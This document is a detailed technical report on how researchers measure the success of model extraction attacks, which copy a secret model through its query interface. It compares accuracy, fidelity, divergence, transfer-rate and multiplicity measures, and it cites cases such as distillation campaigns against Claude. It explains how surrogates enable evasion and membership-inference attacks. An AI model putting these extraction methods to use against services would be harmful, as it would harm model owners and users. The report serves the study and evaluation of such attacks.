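# How the success of model extraction is measured: metrics and test inputs

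## What does model extraction try to copy, and what counts as success?

Model extraction is an attack on a machine-learning model that its owner keeps secret but lets other people use. The attacker sends the model inputs, records its outputs, and builds a copy from the record. The model under attack is the victim model, also called the target, and the copy is the surrogate model, also called the substitute, clone or student. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Amazon's and BigML's commercial prediction services. BigML then charged between ten cents and five dollars for a thousand predictions. Anthropic described a much larger case in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million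 exchanges with its Claude models in order to improve their own models.

How good a copy made this way is depends on what the attacker wanted it for and which inputs it is tested on. A surrogate can match its victim on ordinary photographs and diverge from it on nearly everything else. Researchers use five main measures, which assess different things.

### Training a surrogate on the victim's outputs

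Most work on measurement concerns classifiers. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, and its label for an input is the class it picks. Usually the model first gives each class a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. A model that tells cats, dogs and foxes apart might output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for one photograph. This list is the probability vector, and the class with the largest entry, here "cat", is the top label.

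A query is one input sent to the victim, which returns one output. Services differ in how much of the output they reveal, and an attacker learns more from each query when they reveal more. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish five levels: the top label alone, the top label with its score, the scores of the few highest classes, the scores of all classes, and the logits, which are the raw numbers the model computes before scaling them into probabilities.

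In the usual attack, the attacker collects unlabelled inputs, such as pictures from the web, queries the victim on each, and uses the pairs of input and output as a training set. The attacker then picks an architecture for the surrogate and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, until its outputs on those inputs are close to the victim's. Closeness is commonly measured during training by the cross-entropy loss, which for each input is minus the sum over classes of p × ln q, where p is the victim's probability for the class and q is the surrogate's. If the service returns only a label, p is 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’: Ask ‘Why?’*, point out that the attacker saves the expense of labelling a training set. The same procedure also has a legitimate use, called distillation,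 and Anthropic notes that laboratories routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

Some attacks solve for the model's weights instead of training a copy. The simplest case, from Tramèr and colleagues, is logistic regression, a two-class model that computes its confidence p from an input x with d features as p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)). Rearranging gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β. The attacker can compute the left side from the p that a query returns, so each query gives one linear equation in the d weights w and the constant β. With d + 1 random inputs, the attacker can, with high probability, solve for all of them. The inputs need not resemble the data the model was built for.

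### Three goals, and who has them

Jagielski and colleagues sort what an attacker may be after into three goals.

The easiest goal is task accuracy, which means the surrogate should give the true label as often as possible on inputs from the victim's task. The victim is used only to train the surrogate, so a surrogate that is more accurate than the victim is an even better result.

An attacker who aims for fidelity wants the surrogate to give the same output as the victim, right or wrong, on inputs from some chosen distribution. The surrogate must therefore copy the victim's errors too.

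Functional equivalence requires the surrogate to give the same output as the victim on every possible input, not just on inputs from a particular distribution. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the surrogate must match the victim on 256^3072 images, nearly all of them static that no camera would produce. Identical weights would be a stricter goal, but different weights can compute the same function and then cannot be distinguished by queries. Several later works use "functionally equivalent" for much weaker kinds of similarity; this report uses the strict sense.

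The first two goals conflict whenever the victim makes mistakes. Jagielski and Papernot illustrate this with a plot of points from two classes, divided by three lines. The blue line is the victim's decision boundary, where its label changes, and it puts four points on the wrong side. The green and orange lines are the boundaries of two surrogates. The green line runs at a slightly different angle from the blue one but puts every point on the same side, including the four mistakes, so its surrogate has perfect fidelity on these points. The orange line classifies every point correctly, so its surrogate has perfect accuracy on them but disagrees with the victim on those four. Neither surrogate is functionally equivalent to the victim, because their labels differ from the victim's in the areas between the lines, even where the figure has no points.

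A thief would take the orange line, because the thief wants to stop paying for the service or to sell a competing one, and the victim's mistakes have no value in a product. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes the present-day version of this motive, in which companies copy models to shorten development and make training cheaper.

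The green line suits an attacker who is preparing a further attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes extraction as often a step toward other attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues had already named two of them, evasion and attacks on the privacy of the training data. In evasion, someone who wants to get spam past a filter can examine a surrogate, including its weights, to find a small change to a message that flips its label, and then try the changed message on the real filter. This is more likely to work if the surrogate misclassifies the same messages as the filter. Privacy attacks include membership inference, which tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training set. Such attacks use the model's confidence as a clue, so the surrogate should reproduce the victim's probabilities and not just its labels. Functional equivalence serves an attacker who wants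 to inspect the internal workings of the copy and draw conclusions about the original.

As a rule of thumb, a thief aims for accuracy, but one who wants to swap the copy unnoticed into a system built around the original also needs fidelity. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, question whether even a high-fidelity copy behaves like the original once deployed.

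The attacker and the owner can also judge the same copy by different standards. *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) gives them separate evaluation criteria. An attacker who needs a language model for one job can measure the copy's error over the inputs for that job, while an owner who wants comprehensive protection measures it over the whole input space. If they measure error over different inputs, the attack can succeed by the attacker's criterion while the defence succeeds by the owner's.

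### The general form of a success figure

Most published figures for extraction share one construction. Choose a similarity function S, which takes the two models' outputs for the same input and returns a number. Choose an evaluation distribution D, the source of the inputs for the comparison. Then

success = the average of S(surrogate(x), victim(x)) over inputs x drawn from D.

In practice, the evaluator averages S over a finite sample from D. Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity in this general way, but their experiments use only one S, which is 1 if the top labels match and 0 if they do not. The average is then label agreement, the share of inputs on which both models give the same top label. Many papers call this figure simply "fidelity".

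The score for the same pair of outputs can depend on the choice of S. Suppose the victim returns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the photograph and the surrogate returns (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Both outputs give "cat" the highest probability, so they match fully under label agreement. The total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, is ½(0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The KL divergence, which sums p × ln(p/q) over the classes, where p is the victim's probability and q is the surrogate's, is about 0.10. These last two measure difference, so a lower average means a better copy.

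The input distribution D can also vary. Tramèr and colleagues computed every error twice, once over a test set distributed like the victim's training data and once over inputs drawn uniformly from the whole space of permitted values, where they found that 10,000 draws gave a stable estimate. The first error measures how well the copy will do in ordinary use, and the second estimates the fraction of the entire input space on which the models disagree. A figure for agreement between the models is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the input distribution.

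Functional equivalence is the strictest case, requiring perfect similarity for every choice of S and D. No finite sample can establish it, and checking it is computationally hard in general, even with both models' weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) replaces it with a criterion that an evaluator can estimate. Two models are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the set. In the terms used above, S is 1 when the outputs differ by at most ε and 0 otherwise, and the average of S must be at least 1 − δ.

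The transfer rate of adversarial examples also fits, though less neatly. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a model misclassify it. The attacker makes such examples on the surrogate, and the transfer rate is the share of them that the victim also misclassifies. So D consists of inputs that the surrogate misclassifies, and S records whether the victim misclassifies each one too. To determine S, the evaluator needs either the correct label or the victim's output before the change. D also depends on the surrogate, so two surrogates under comparison are tested on different sets of inputs.

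Test accuracy compares surrogate(x) with the true label y. The calculation does not involve the victim and can be done for a model trained without any access to it, so test accuracy alone cannot show that any copying took place.

Parameter distance is excluded for the opposite reason. It compares the victim's weights directly with the surrogate's. Carlini and colleagues, for example, report the largest gap between corresponding weights alongside their functional measure. The comparison uses no input x, so there is no D to choose and nothing to average over.

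### Query distribution and evaluation distribution

An extraction experiment uses two different sets of inputs. While building the surrogate, the attacker sends the victim inputs from the query distribution. The surrogate is later judged on inputs from the evaluation distribution, D above.

The inputs used to query the victim can differ greatly from those used to test the copy. In *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025), the attacker cannot get at the victim's training distribution and queries with a large public collection of natural images. The evaluation uses the victim's own held-out test set, which is data from the victim's task that was not used in its training. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) finds four kinds of query data in attacks on image classifiers: data from the victim's own distribution, different data from the same subject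 area, unrelated images, and synthetic inputs generated without any real data. Attacks using any of the four can be scored on the same test set. The starkest example is the equation-solving attack on logistic regression, which queries with random numbers and produces a copy that works on real records.

An attacker's queries do not always come from a fixed distribution. Wang and colleagues distinguish batch querying, in which the attacker chooses all inputs beforehand, from sequential querying, in which earlier outputs guide the choice of the next input. A sequential attacker may concentrate queries near the victim's decision boundary. The evaluation distribution should stay the same however the attacker chooses queries, or a change in tactics will look like a change in the quality of the copy.

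Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks that exploit a model's explanations of its outputs, describe the common aim of extraction as a surrogate that agrees with the victim "on a query distribution". This wording is loose and could mean three things. It could mean agreement on the inputs the attacker sent, which is almost worthless as evidence because a lookup table of stored outputs would score 100 per cent. It could mean agreement on fresh inputs from the same source, which shows that the surrogate has learned something general about that source. Or it could mean agreement on other inputs, such as those from the victim's real task or random pixels. This last kind of agreement has to be tested separately because, as Baltz and colleagues explain, queries constrain the surrogate only on a finite part of the input space, and many different models can give the same answers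 there.

### The five measures

The table sets out the measures and what an evaluator needs in order to compute them.

| Measure | What it compares | What the evaluator needs | Goal it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | Surrogate's top label with the true label | Labelled test inputs; no access to the victim | Task accuracy |
| Label agreement | Top labels of surrogate and victim | Victim's top label for each evaluation input | Fidelity |
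| Divergence between output probabilities (KL divergence, total variation distance) | Full probability vectors of surrogate and victim | Victim's scores for all classes | Fidelity, including the victim's confidence |
| Transfer rate | Effect on the victim of adversarial examples made on the surrogate | Victim's top label for each example, and a reference label for the unchanged input | Fidelity near the decision boundary, for evasion |
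| Parameter distance | Weights of surrogate and victim | Both sets of weights, in matching architectures | Functional equivalence, by recovery of the weights |

The evaluator in the third column usually has more access to the victim than a real attacker would. In most experiments the researchers train the victim themselves, as Tramèr and colleagues did in their own accounts on the commercial services, so they can query it without limit or read its weights. A real attacker has to send more queries to measure agreement and cannot compute parameter distance. Test accuracy is the only one of the five numbers that an attacker with a labelled test set can check without querying the victim further.

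## What do test accuracy and label agreement measure, and what do they hide?

Test accuracy and label agreement both come from counting labels over a test set of N inputs. Write s(x) for the surrogate's top label on input x, v(x) for the victim's, and y for the true label. Then

test accuracy of the surrogate = (number of inputs with s(x) = y) ÷ N

label agreement = (number of inputs with s(x) = v(x)) ÷ N.

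The victim has a test accuracy too, with v(x) in place of s(x).

As Tramèr and colleagues mention in a footnote, a surrogate may predict the true labels better than the victim does and still match the victim poorly. If the victim is right on 70 of 100 inputs and the surrogate on 95, then on at least 25 inputs the surrogate is right where the victim is wrong, so agreement cannot exceed 75%.

Test accuracy and label agreement are easy to confuse because of the terms papers use. Tramèr and colleagues use "extraction accuracy" for agreement with the victim, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) defines the term in much the same way but lists fidelity as a separate metric. The safest way to tell which figure a paper reports is to check whether its formula contains the true label y, which only test accuracy uses.

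### How the two figures constrain each other

Every test input falls into one of five cases.

| Case | Do the labels agree? | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | Yes | r |
| Only the victim right | No | p |
| Only the surrogate right | No | q |
| Both wrong, with the same label | Yes | w |
| Both wrong, with different labels | No | u |

The victim's accuracy is a = r + p, the surrogate's is b = r + q, and agreement is r + w.

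The accuracies of the two models, a and b, limit how often their labels can agree. If p is the share of inputs that only the first model labels correctly, and q is the share that only the second does, then a − b = p − q, so p + q is at least |a − b|. The models disagree on all of these inputs, so agreement is at most 1 − |a − b|.

The lower bound on agreement comes from the models' error rates. If the victim has accuracy a and the surrogate has accuracy b, they are wrong on shares 1 − a and 1 − b of the inputs. Together, these errors cover at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the inputs. On the rest, both models are right and therefore agree, so agreement is at least a + b − 1. If that number is negative, it imposes no limit, and with three or more classes agreement can then fall to zero.

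Two models that are both 90% accurate can agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of inputs. On 10,000 inputs, each makes 1,000 errors. If they make the same errors with the same wrong labels, they agree on every input. If they never err on the same input, they disagree on 2,000 inputs and agreement is 80%. If they err on the same 1,000 inputs but choose different wrong labels each time, agreement is 90%. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares neural networks with people, uses a related measure that counts any two errors on the same input as a match, so this last pair would score 100%.

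Two classifiers can agree on as few points as their accuracies allow. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 data points and four linear classifiers, each of which misclassifies a different quarter of the points. All four are 75% accurate, the best a linear classifier can do on these points, and any two of them agree on exactly 50 points.

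The range of agreement that two models' accuracies permit shrinks as the models improve. Two models at 99% accuracy must agree on at least 98% of the inputs, so a high agreement figure adds little to the accuracies. Agreement is most informative when the victim is often wrong. In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) attacked graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. One victim predicts product ratings on a five-point scale and is right only about 42% of the time, yet the best surrogates agree with it on at least 93% of the test items. Their accuracy must therefore be within 7 points of 42%, which looks poor on its own. But the victim is wrong on 58% of the items and the models disagree on at most 7%, so the surrogates repeat the victim's exact wrong answer on at least 51% of the items, or nearly nine-tenths of its mistakes.

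The ceiling can also reveal inconsistent results. On another graph in the same benchmark, called Photo, the surrogates from one attack average 96.3% accuracy and 97.8% agreement at the largest query budget, which is possible only if the victim is at least 94.1% accurate. Those from another attack average 50.3% and 77.5%, which is possible only if the victim is no more than 72.8% accurate. The two pairs of figures therefore cannot both come from copies of the same victims tested on the same inputs.

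Both bounds assume that the victim always gives the same label for the same input. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, study spiking networks that convert each pixel into random pulses, so a repeated query can return a different label. They queried each test input 25 times and averaged the frequency of the most common label. This average estimates the highest expected agreement between any surrogate and a single answer from the victim. It was 80.9% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 99.7% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One attack on MNIST produced surrogates that agreed with the spiking network on 90.3% of the digits and with an ordinary network on 96.1%, so randomness in the test answers can explain very little of that gap.

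### When the two figures nearly coincide

Jagielski and colleagues reported both accuracy and agreement for surrogates of two image classifiers. One victim was trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and was 97.36% accurate on 26,032 test images. The other was trained on CIFAR-10 and was 95.75% accurate on 10,000 test images. The attacker had the victim's training images without their labels and queried the victim on 250, 1,000 or 4,000 of them. Fully supervised training used only the queried images, while MixMatch also learned from the remaining images by guessing their labels. Each cell below gives the surrogate's accuracy and then its agreement with the victim, in per cent.

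| Data set and method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, fully supervised | 79.25 / 79.48 | 89.47 / 89.87 | 94.25 / 94.71 |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 95.82 / 96.38 | 96.87 / 97.45 | 97.07 / 97.61 |
| CIFAR-10, fully supervised | 53.35 / 53.61 | 73.47 / 73.96 | 86.51 / 87.37 |
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 87.98 / 88.79 | 90.63 / 91.39 | 93.29 / 93.99 |

Agreement and the surrogate's accuracy never differ by as much as one point, and the five cases show why. Agreement minus accuracy is (r + w) − (r + q) = w − q, the share of inputs on which the surrogate repeats the victim's mistake minus the share on which it is right and the victim is wrong. Both shares include only inputs the victim gets wrong, so the gap cannot exceed the victim's error rate, which is 2.64% for SVHN and 4.25% for CIFAR-10. With victims this accurate, the two numbers would be close for any surrogate,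 faithful or not.

The second number still shows that the surrogates repeated the victim's mistakes more often than they corrected them, because the gap is positive in all twelve pairs. The gap also limits how many mistakes they can have copied. For MixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 queries, w − q is 0.70% and w + q is at most 4.25%, so w lies between 0.70% and about 2.5%. The surrogate therefore reproduced between a sixth and three-fifths of the victim's errors. The same calculation for SVHN gives between a fifth and three-fifths. These ranges are approximate because the published figures summarise five trials. But a surrogate with 97.61% agreement still failed to reproduce about two-fifths or more of the victim's mistakes, and those mistakes distinguish a faithful copy from a merely competent model. Reporting agreement on only the inputs that the victim gets wrong would replace the range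 with a single number.

MixMatch with 250 queries also beats fully supervised training with 4,000 on both measures and both data sets, which Jagielski and colleagues attribute to the unlabelled images. Agreement rose because the surrogate learned the task better, even though it received far fewer answers from the victim. A rise in agreement is therefore weak evidence that more of the victim's particular behaviour has leaked. How much two models would agree without any theft has to be measured separately.

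### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another sample from the same source would give a slightly different figure. If the inputs are independent draws, the usual 95% margin for an agreement rate A measured on n inputs is

±1.96 × √(A(1 − A)/n).

For 93% agreement on 10,000 inputs, the margin of error is ±0.5 percentage points, so the rate over the whole source of inputs plausibly lies between 92.5% and 93.5%. This margin relies on a normal approximation. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) instead applies Hoeffding's inequality to measured agreement rates, which doesn't need the approximation but gives a wider margin, here about ±1.4 points.

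Smaller test sets are common when the victim is a commercial service. In *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) copied a model sold by Clarifai that flags images unsuitable for the workplace. They report 95.1% agreement between the copy and the original after 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16. They measured agreement on 2,000 images, more than they used to make the copy. With a test set of that size, the margin of error is about ±0.9 points.

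The margin of error on the difference between two figures can be much smaller than the margin on either figure. In the CIFAR-10 results above, accuracy and agreement are measured on the same test images, and only the images the victim misclassifies contribute to the gap between them. For a single surrogate, this keeps the margin on the gap to about ±0.4 points or less. The 0.70-point gap for MixMatch with 4,000 queries exceeds that margin, but the 0.26-point gap for fully supervised training with 250 queries could be due to chance.

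An extracted model can agree with the original on every sampled input and still disagree on others. Suppose the two disagree on a share d of inputs. The chance of seeing no disagreement in n random draws is (1 − d)^n, roughly e^(−dn), which drops below 5% once d exceeds about 3/n. If 10,000 draws show no disagreement, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, or 300 inputs per million.

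The bound is loose when the test set is small. Tramèr and colleagues held out 30% of the Iris data set, which has 150 records of flowers, for testing. Their copy of a logistic regression model gave the same label as the victim on all of the roughly 45 test flowers, but that result alone is consistent with a disagreement rate of more than 6%. Better evidence is that the two models' probabilities also matched, with an average total variation distance below 10^−7.

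These margins account only for the random choice of test inputs used to evaluate one finished surrogate. Running the attack again can change the result far more. In *GraphIP-Bench*, an attack called CEGA averaged 54.1% agreement on one graph with the largest query budget, with a standard deviation of 33.4 points over three runs.

### What an average hides

A surrogate that agrees with the victim on 95% of 10,000 records disagrees on 500. If 1,000 of the records belong to one group of people, all 500 disagreements could be in that group, leaving 50% agreement for that group and 100% for everyone else. Overall agreement would also be 95% if the disagreements were spread evenly.

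Individual predictions can also depend on which of several equally good models someone uses. Marx and colleagues call this predictive multiplicity and measure it in two ways, both of which compare a reference model with a set of competitors that perform almost as well, which other authors call a Rashomon set. Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single competitor differs from the reference. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one competitor differs from it. In the example of the four classifiers, discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%. On COMPAS, a data set used to predict reoffending, they found a linear model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but changed the prediction for over 17% of people. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44% of people.

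Baltz and colleagues apply these measures to stolen models. They used 60% of each data set's records to train the victim, 20% for the attack and 20% for testing. For each data set, they ran two attacks once each against a single victim. Knockoff Nets chooses its queries adaptively, using a reward based on the surrogate's loss. The other, which they call prediction-API stealing, is the usual attack on a service that returns probabilities.

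They then made variants of each surrogate with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. They used ten dropout rates, from 1% to 10%, and sampled 5,000 variants at each rate, or 500 for text. The tasks were:

- **Census records:** three yes-or-no predictions from the Folktables collection, covering income above $50,000, employment, and whether a person stayed in the same home over the past year. Victim and surrogate were small networks with one hidden layer.
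- **Medical images:** breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays, with ResNet-50 networks.
- **Text:** the sentiment of financial phrases, with the language model BERT.

The table gives the paper's main results. Agreement is measured between the dropout variants and the victim. Ambiguity and discrepancy cover dropout rates up to 3%, except for the chest X-rays, where they cover all ten rates. A dash marks a number that the paper's text does not give.

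| Task | Agreement with victim | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | above 91% (Knockoff Nets); mostly above 85% (prediction API) | 20–74% | 8–10% |
| Employment | about 95%; above 94% | 28–65% | 3.8–5% |
| Same home | nearly 100%; above 94% | 40–100% | near 0 |
| Chest X-rays | about 96% for both attacks | 30–74% | below 4.4% |
| Retinal scans (prediction API only) | 92–93% | 73–79% | – |
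| Breast ultrasound | about 81% for both attacks | above 80% at a rate of 3% | – |
| Financial text | 92–94% | 14–32% | – |

Baltz and colleagues conclude that high agreement does not make a stolen model interchangeable with its victim. The ambiguity column shows that on several tasks, most people or images could receive a different label from some near-equivalent copy. This is weaker support for the conclusion than it may seem, because one copy that disagrees among 5,000 is enough to count an input as ambiguous.

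Suppose each of 5,000 variants flips each of the surrogate's predictions independently with probability 1 in 1,000. Any one variant then differs from the surrogate on about 0.1% of inputs. The chance that no variant flips the prediction for a given input is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%, so ambiguity is above 99%. Under the same assumption, one flip in every 10,000 predictions would produce an ambiguity of about 40%. Real flips cluster on borderline inputs, so these rates are only illustrative, but they give the same pattern as the same-home task, where ambiguity reaches 100% although no single variant differs noticeably from the surrogate.

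Ambiguity also grows with the number of models sampled. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024), which introduced the sampling method, notes that any finite sample underestimates the multiplicity of the full set and larger samples come closer to it. The text task used 500 variants instead of 5,000, so its lower ambiguity cannot show that text models are easier to copy faithfully.

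Nearly tied scores also inflate the figure. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) attributes high ambiguity on COMPAS and other data to classifiers that give the classes similar scores on most samples, so that a slight change flips the label. Baltz and colleagues therefore also report Rashomon Capacity, which measures how much the predicted probabilities vary across models and is zero when all the models return the same probabilities. On the income task, it rose from 0.22 to 0.69 under prediction-API stealing, so the scores themselves changed considerably.

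Discrepancy is a better guide to what an attacker would end up with. If every variant differs from the surrogate on at most a share δ of inputs, any two variants differ from each other on at most 2δ. For the chest X-rays, 2δ is under 9%, although ambiguity reaches 74%. The average over pairs of models, which *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) lists as pairwise disagreement, would have to stay below the same limit. Discrepancy is largest for the income result, where a near-equivalent copy could change the prediction for up to one person in ten.

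The use of dropout also weakens the inference. An attacker deploys one surrogate with dropout switched off, so the variants are hypothetical neighbours of that surrogate, not the copies that other attackers would obtain. Some may not even be near-equivalent, because agreement on the income task falls visibly as the dropout rate increases. Baltz and colleagues regard their results as conservative, since the variants cover only the neighbourhood of one surrogate and the surrogates share the victim's architecture. They may be right, but they ran only one extraction per attack and data set, which is too few to tell. Training many surrogates from scratch on the same query answers and comparing them in pairs would test the claim directly.

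To assess fairness on the census tasks, Baltz and colleagues compared people recorded as White alone with those recorded as Black or African American alone. They computed the gaps between the two groups in positive prediction rate, false positive rate and true positive rate, and the sum of the last two gaps. These gaps varied across the variants of a surrogate, most clearly for income, even though overall agreement stayed high. The paper is inconsistent about the other tasks. Its results section describes the gaps as stable for the same-home task and variable for employment, but its discussion lists the same-home task as one of the two that varied most. Because the variants again come from dropout, the spread does not show how far a deployed copy would depart from its victim. An evaluator can measure that without variants by computing the actual surrogate's agreement with the victim within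 each group and comparing the two models' fairness gaps.

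## How much would two models agree without any theft?

Two image classifiers trained separately will give most photographs the same label, because both are usually right. A surrogate's agreement with its victim therefore means little unless it is compared with how often the two models would have agreed without extraction. Researchers can calculate this baseline from the two models' accuracies, or they can train a control model without access to the victim and measure how often it agrees with the victim. The calculation takes one line but usually sets the baseline too low.

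### Agreement from independent errors

Suppose a victim with accuracy a and a surrogate with accuracy b sort inputs into K classes, and an error by one model makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. Both models are then right on a share ab of the inputs and both wrong on a share (1 − a)(1 − b). If each spreads its errors evenly over the K − 1 wrong labels, two wrong answers match with probability 1/(K − 1). The expected agreement is

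e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(K − 1).

If two models are each 90% accurate on a ten-class task, e is 0.81 + 0.01/9, or about 81%. At 95% accuracy it is about 90%, and at 50% it is about 28%.

A chance-corrected score shows how far the measured agreement A exceeds this baseline, as a share of the greatest possible excess:

κ = (A − e)/(1 − e).

κ is 0 when the models agree no more than independent models would and 1 when they always agree. Jagielski and colleagues advise comparing the 93.4% agreement in one of their experiments with the models' 90% accuracy. With ten classes, these figures give κ = 0.65.

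The formula comes from Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between people who sort the same items, but Cohen's e depends only on how often each rater uses each label. With ten equally common classes, it is 10%, which would raise κ in this example to 0.93. That baseline suits raters who guess, whereas two trained classifiers agree mainly because both are accurate. Error consistency, the measure from *Beyond accuracy*, corrects for accuracy but compares only whether each model is right or wrong.

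*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure that corrects for accuracy, counts different wrong answers as disagreement and also uses the models' probabilities. It defines observed agreement as the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew at random from its own probabilities. CAPA is therefore a poor test of copying when the victim is unsure. If a victim always gives the true class a probability of 0.7 and the other two classes 0.2 and 0.1, a perfect copy has an observed agreement of 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. The agreement expected from the models' accuracy is 0.535, so the copy scores only about 0.01.

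When the two accuracies are equal, κ equals the share of inputs on which the surrogate copies the victim's answer, provided those inputs are chosen at random and the surrogate answers independently on the rest. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove this for Cohen's kappa in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. When the accuracies differ, they limit how high κ can be. On CIFAR-10, the least accurate surrogate of Jagielski and colleagues has a κ of 0.05 out of a possible 0.13 for its accuracy, and their best surrogate has 0.44 out of a possible 0.77. Some of the difference between the two scores therefore reflects accuracy alone.

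Small test sets also make these scores unreliable. When Klein and colleagues simulated error consistency, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 test items. They recommend computing the interval by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the test items with replacement many times and recalculating the score each time.

### Hard inputs are hard for every model

The independence calculation treats all inputs as equally hard. Suppose instead that every model labels the same 80% of the images correctly and has an even chance of being right on each of the rest. Each model is still 90% accurate. Two unconnected models agree on all the easy images and about 28% of the hard ones, so they agree on 85.6% overall and κ is 0.24. If all the errors on each hard image also fall on the same wrong label, agreement rises to 90% and κ to 0.47. Reading κ as the share of answers copied would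 then wrongly suggest that one model took nearly half its answers from the other.

Real models show both effects. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tested six language models on 2,492 questions about Bazi, a Chinese form of fortune-telling. All six were right on 44.9% of the questions and all six were wrong on 8.2%. If their errors had been independent and all six were still right on 44.9%, all six would have been wrong on at most about four questions in a million.

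Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On the HELM leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions mostly have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

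Mistakes in the answer key can exaggerate this effect, because two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error when the key is wrong. Such mistakes probably explain only a small part of the effect. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different models' errors on rough numerical estimates had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

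A better calculation would allow for the difficulty of each question. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, do this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i). Here θ_j is the model's ability, d_i sets how easy the question is, a_i sets how much ability matters for it, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. They fitted this to the HELM and Hugging Face answers and looked for agreement it didn't explain. Much of the excess agreement measured against simpler baselines disappeared, and for some pairs of models the excess became slightly negative.

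This correction can also remove too much of the agreement. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. When they fitted the method to OpenAI's models alone, the correlations among those models shrank to noise, because questions that all of them failed counted as hard. The correlations reappeared as models from other developers joined the pool. Similarly, if most of the models used to estimate difficulty in an extraction study are surrogates of one victim, inputs that the victim gets wrong will look hard, and the evidence of copying will vanish. The pool should therefore consist of varied models with no link to the victim.

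Researchers still dispute how much of the excess agreement comes from question difficulty. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models, pairing only models from different developers, and found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Either way, assuming that two models' answers are statistically independent gives the wrong baseline for a claim of copying.

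Kim and colleagues also found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Agreement of 60% is usual and needs no special explanation, but agreement this high does. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on errors by about 8 percentage points, so a control model should have the same architecture as the surrogate.

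### A student taught by a different teacher

An experimenter can build a control that has the same sources of shared error, instead of modelling every source. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) does this for distillation, where a teacher network takes the place of the victim and a student network takes the place of the surrogate.

They train a student s on the outputs of a teacher t. They then take a second teacher t′, trained independently, and distil a student s′ from it by an identical procedure. Finally, they measure how well each student agrees with t, the teacher that s′ never learned from. The result of interest is the gap

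agreement(t, s) − agreement(t, s′).

Both students benefit from learning the task, having a teacher and the training recipe, and both are tested on the same hard inputs. If the students are about equally accurate, these influences largely cancel, and the gap isolates what s learned about t in particular. Any quirks the two teachers share, for instance because they trained on the same data, also cancel.

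The main experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The teacher was an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks, whose probabilities are averaged, and the student was a single ResNet-56. Stanton and colleagues tried many ways of varying the training images. Blending pairs of images worked best, with 86% agreement between student and teacher on the test set, compared with 84.5% for the usual flips and crops. Control students, which had learned from a different teacher, often agreed with this one nearly as well. Most of the 86% agreement is therefore not evidence that the student learned anything specific to its teacher.

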